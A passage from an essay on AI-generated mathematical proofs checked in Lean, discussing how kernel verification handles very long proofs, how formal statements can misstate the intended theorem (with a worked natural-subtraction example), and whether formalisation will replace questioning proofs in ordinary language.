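In autumn 2026 several AI-generated proofs of major conjectures came out in Lean, some of which Liu lists. In September OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Their Lean proof has about 230,000 lines. In November L. Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines and came with only a short explanatory note.

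No verifier could establish that 17 million lines are correct by asking about the ones that look weakest. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every inference, so a single invalid step anywhere makes the whole proof fail. This solves the problem with long proofs that random questioning could not. A cognitive well can't form either, because no revision can get an invalid step past the kernel.

The kernel checks the formal theorem, which may differ from the one people care about. Mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement of OpenAI's September result captured the informal one. As Idrissi points out, someone has to compare the two and inspect the axioms the proof depends on.

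Translating a problem into Lean can change its meaning, as an invented example shows. Suppose we want to know whether infinitely many pairs of natural numbers satisfy n! + 1 = m², where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Someone rewrites the equation as m² − n! − 1 = 0 and enters it in Lean using natural numbers, for which Lean's subtraction stops at zero. Since 1 − 720 is then 0, n = 6 and m = 1 count as a solution, although 6! + 1 is 721, not 1. The same happens for every larger n, so Lean would correctly accept a very short proof that the rewritten equation has infinitely many solutions.

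A verifier could expose this by asking for the first few solutions of the formal equation. The original equation has solutions at n = 4, 5 and 7 (for example, 4! + 1 = 25 = 5²) but none at n = 6. Because the question is about the statement, neither side has to read the proof to answer it.

Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point AI agents at more than 45,000 open problems, uses a machine check to decide which proofs to accept. DeMillo reports in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) that thousands of accepted submissions still need human assessment and that many turned out to address the wrong question. The post gives no error rate, but Feng and colleagues found the same problem of misstated theorems, and the formal check did not prevent it here.

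### Whether Lean makes such debate a stopgap

One view is that people question proofs in English only because translating them into Lean has taken a lot of work, and the work required is falling quickly. In late 2025, Le Duc and Liberti had a certificate for one of their five olympiad proofs. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Gemini had written a proof about a model of plasma and Claude Code had helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, which gave a guarantee that neither model could offer alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more than a thousand times as long. If a model can translate its own proof with little effort, a reader has little reason to rely on another model's opinion of the English version.

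The opposing view is that most mathematical claims will stay outside Lean. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny share of the research literature has been formalized, which limits what a formal prover can build on. Liu adds that some geometric arguments are hard to write down rigorously. Hilbert defined formal proof about a century ago, but Nesterov reports in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) knowing of no mathematician who has tried to publish a proof that strictly follows the definition. Some questions, such as whether a result is new, also have no formal answer. Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature took longer than any other part of their work.

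Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman describes Lean as a mechanised form of the sceptic's role in a proof. Friedman believes results checked in Lean, but considers this an appeal to authority until one has studied the argument and become convinced of it. Even after Lean has checked every step of a 17-million-line proof, a person who wants to learn from it will have to ask questions about it in ordinary language.

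Once a finished proof of a precisely stated theorem has been formalised in Lean, further questioning of its steps seems to add almost nothing. During the search for a proof, however, most ideas fail, and finding a small counterexample takes much less work than trying to formalise a false lemma. Wolz suggests combining questioning with formalisation, using Lean to find gaps as well as to certify the result. If the translation into Lean stalls at a step, the verifier can ask the prover about it. The cause may be a known theorem missing from Lean's library, or it may be a gap in the English argument.
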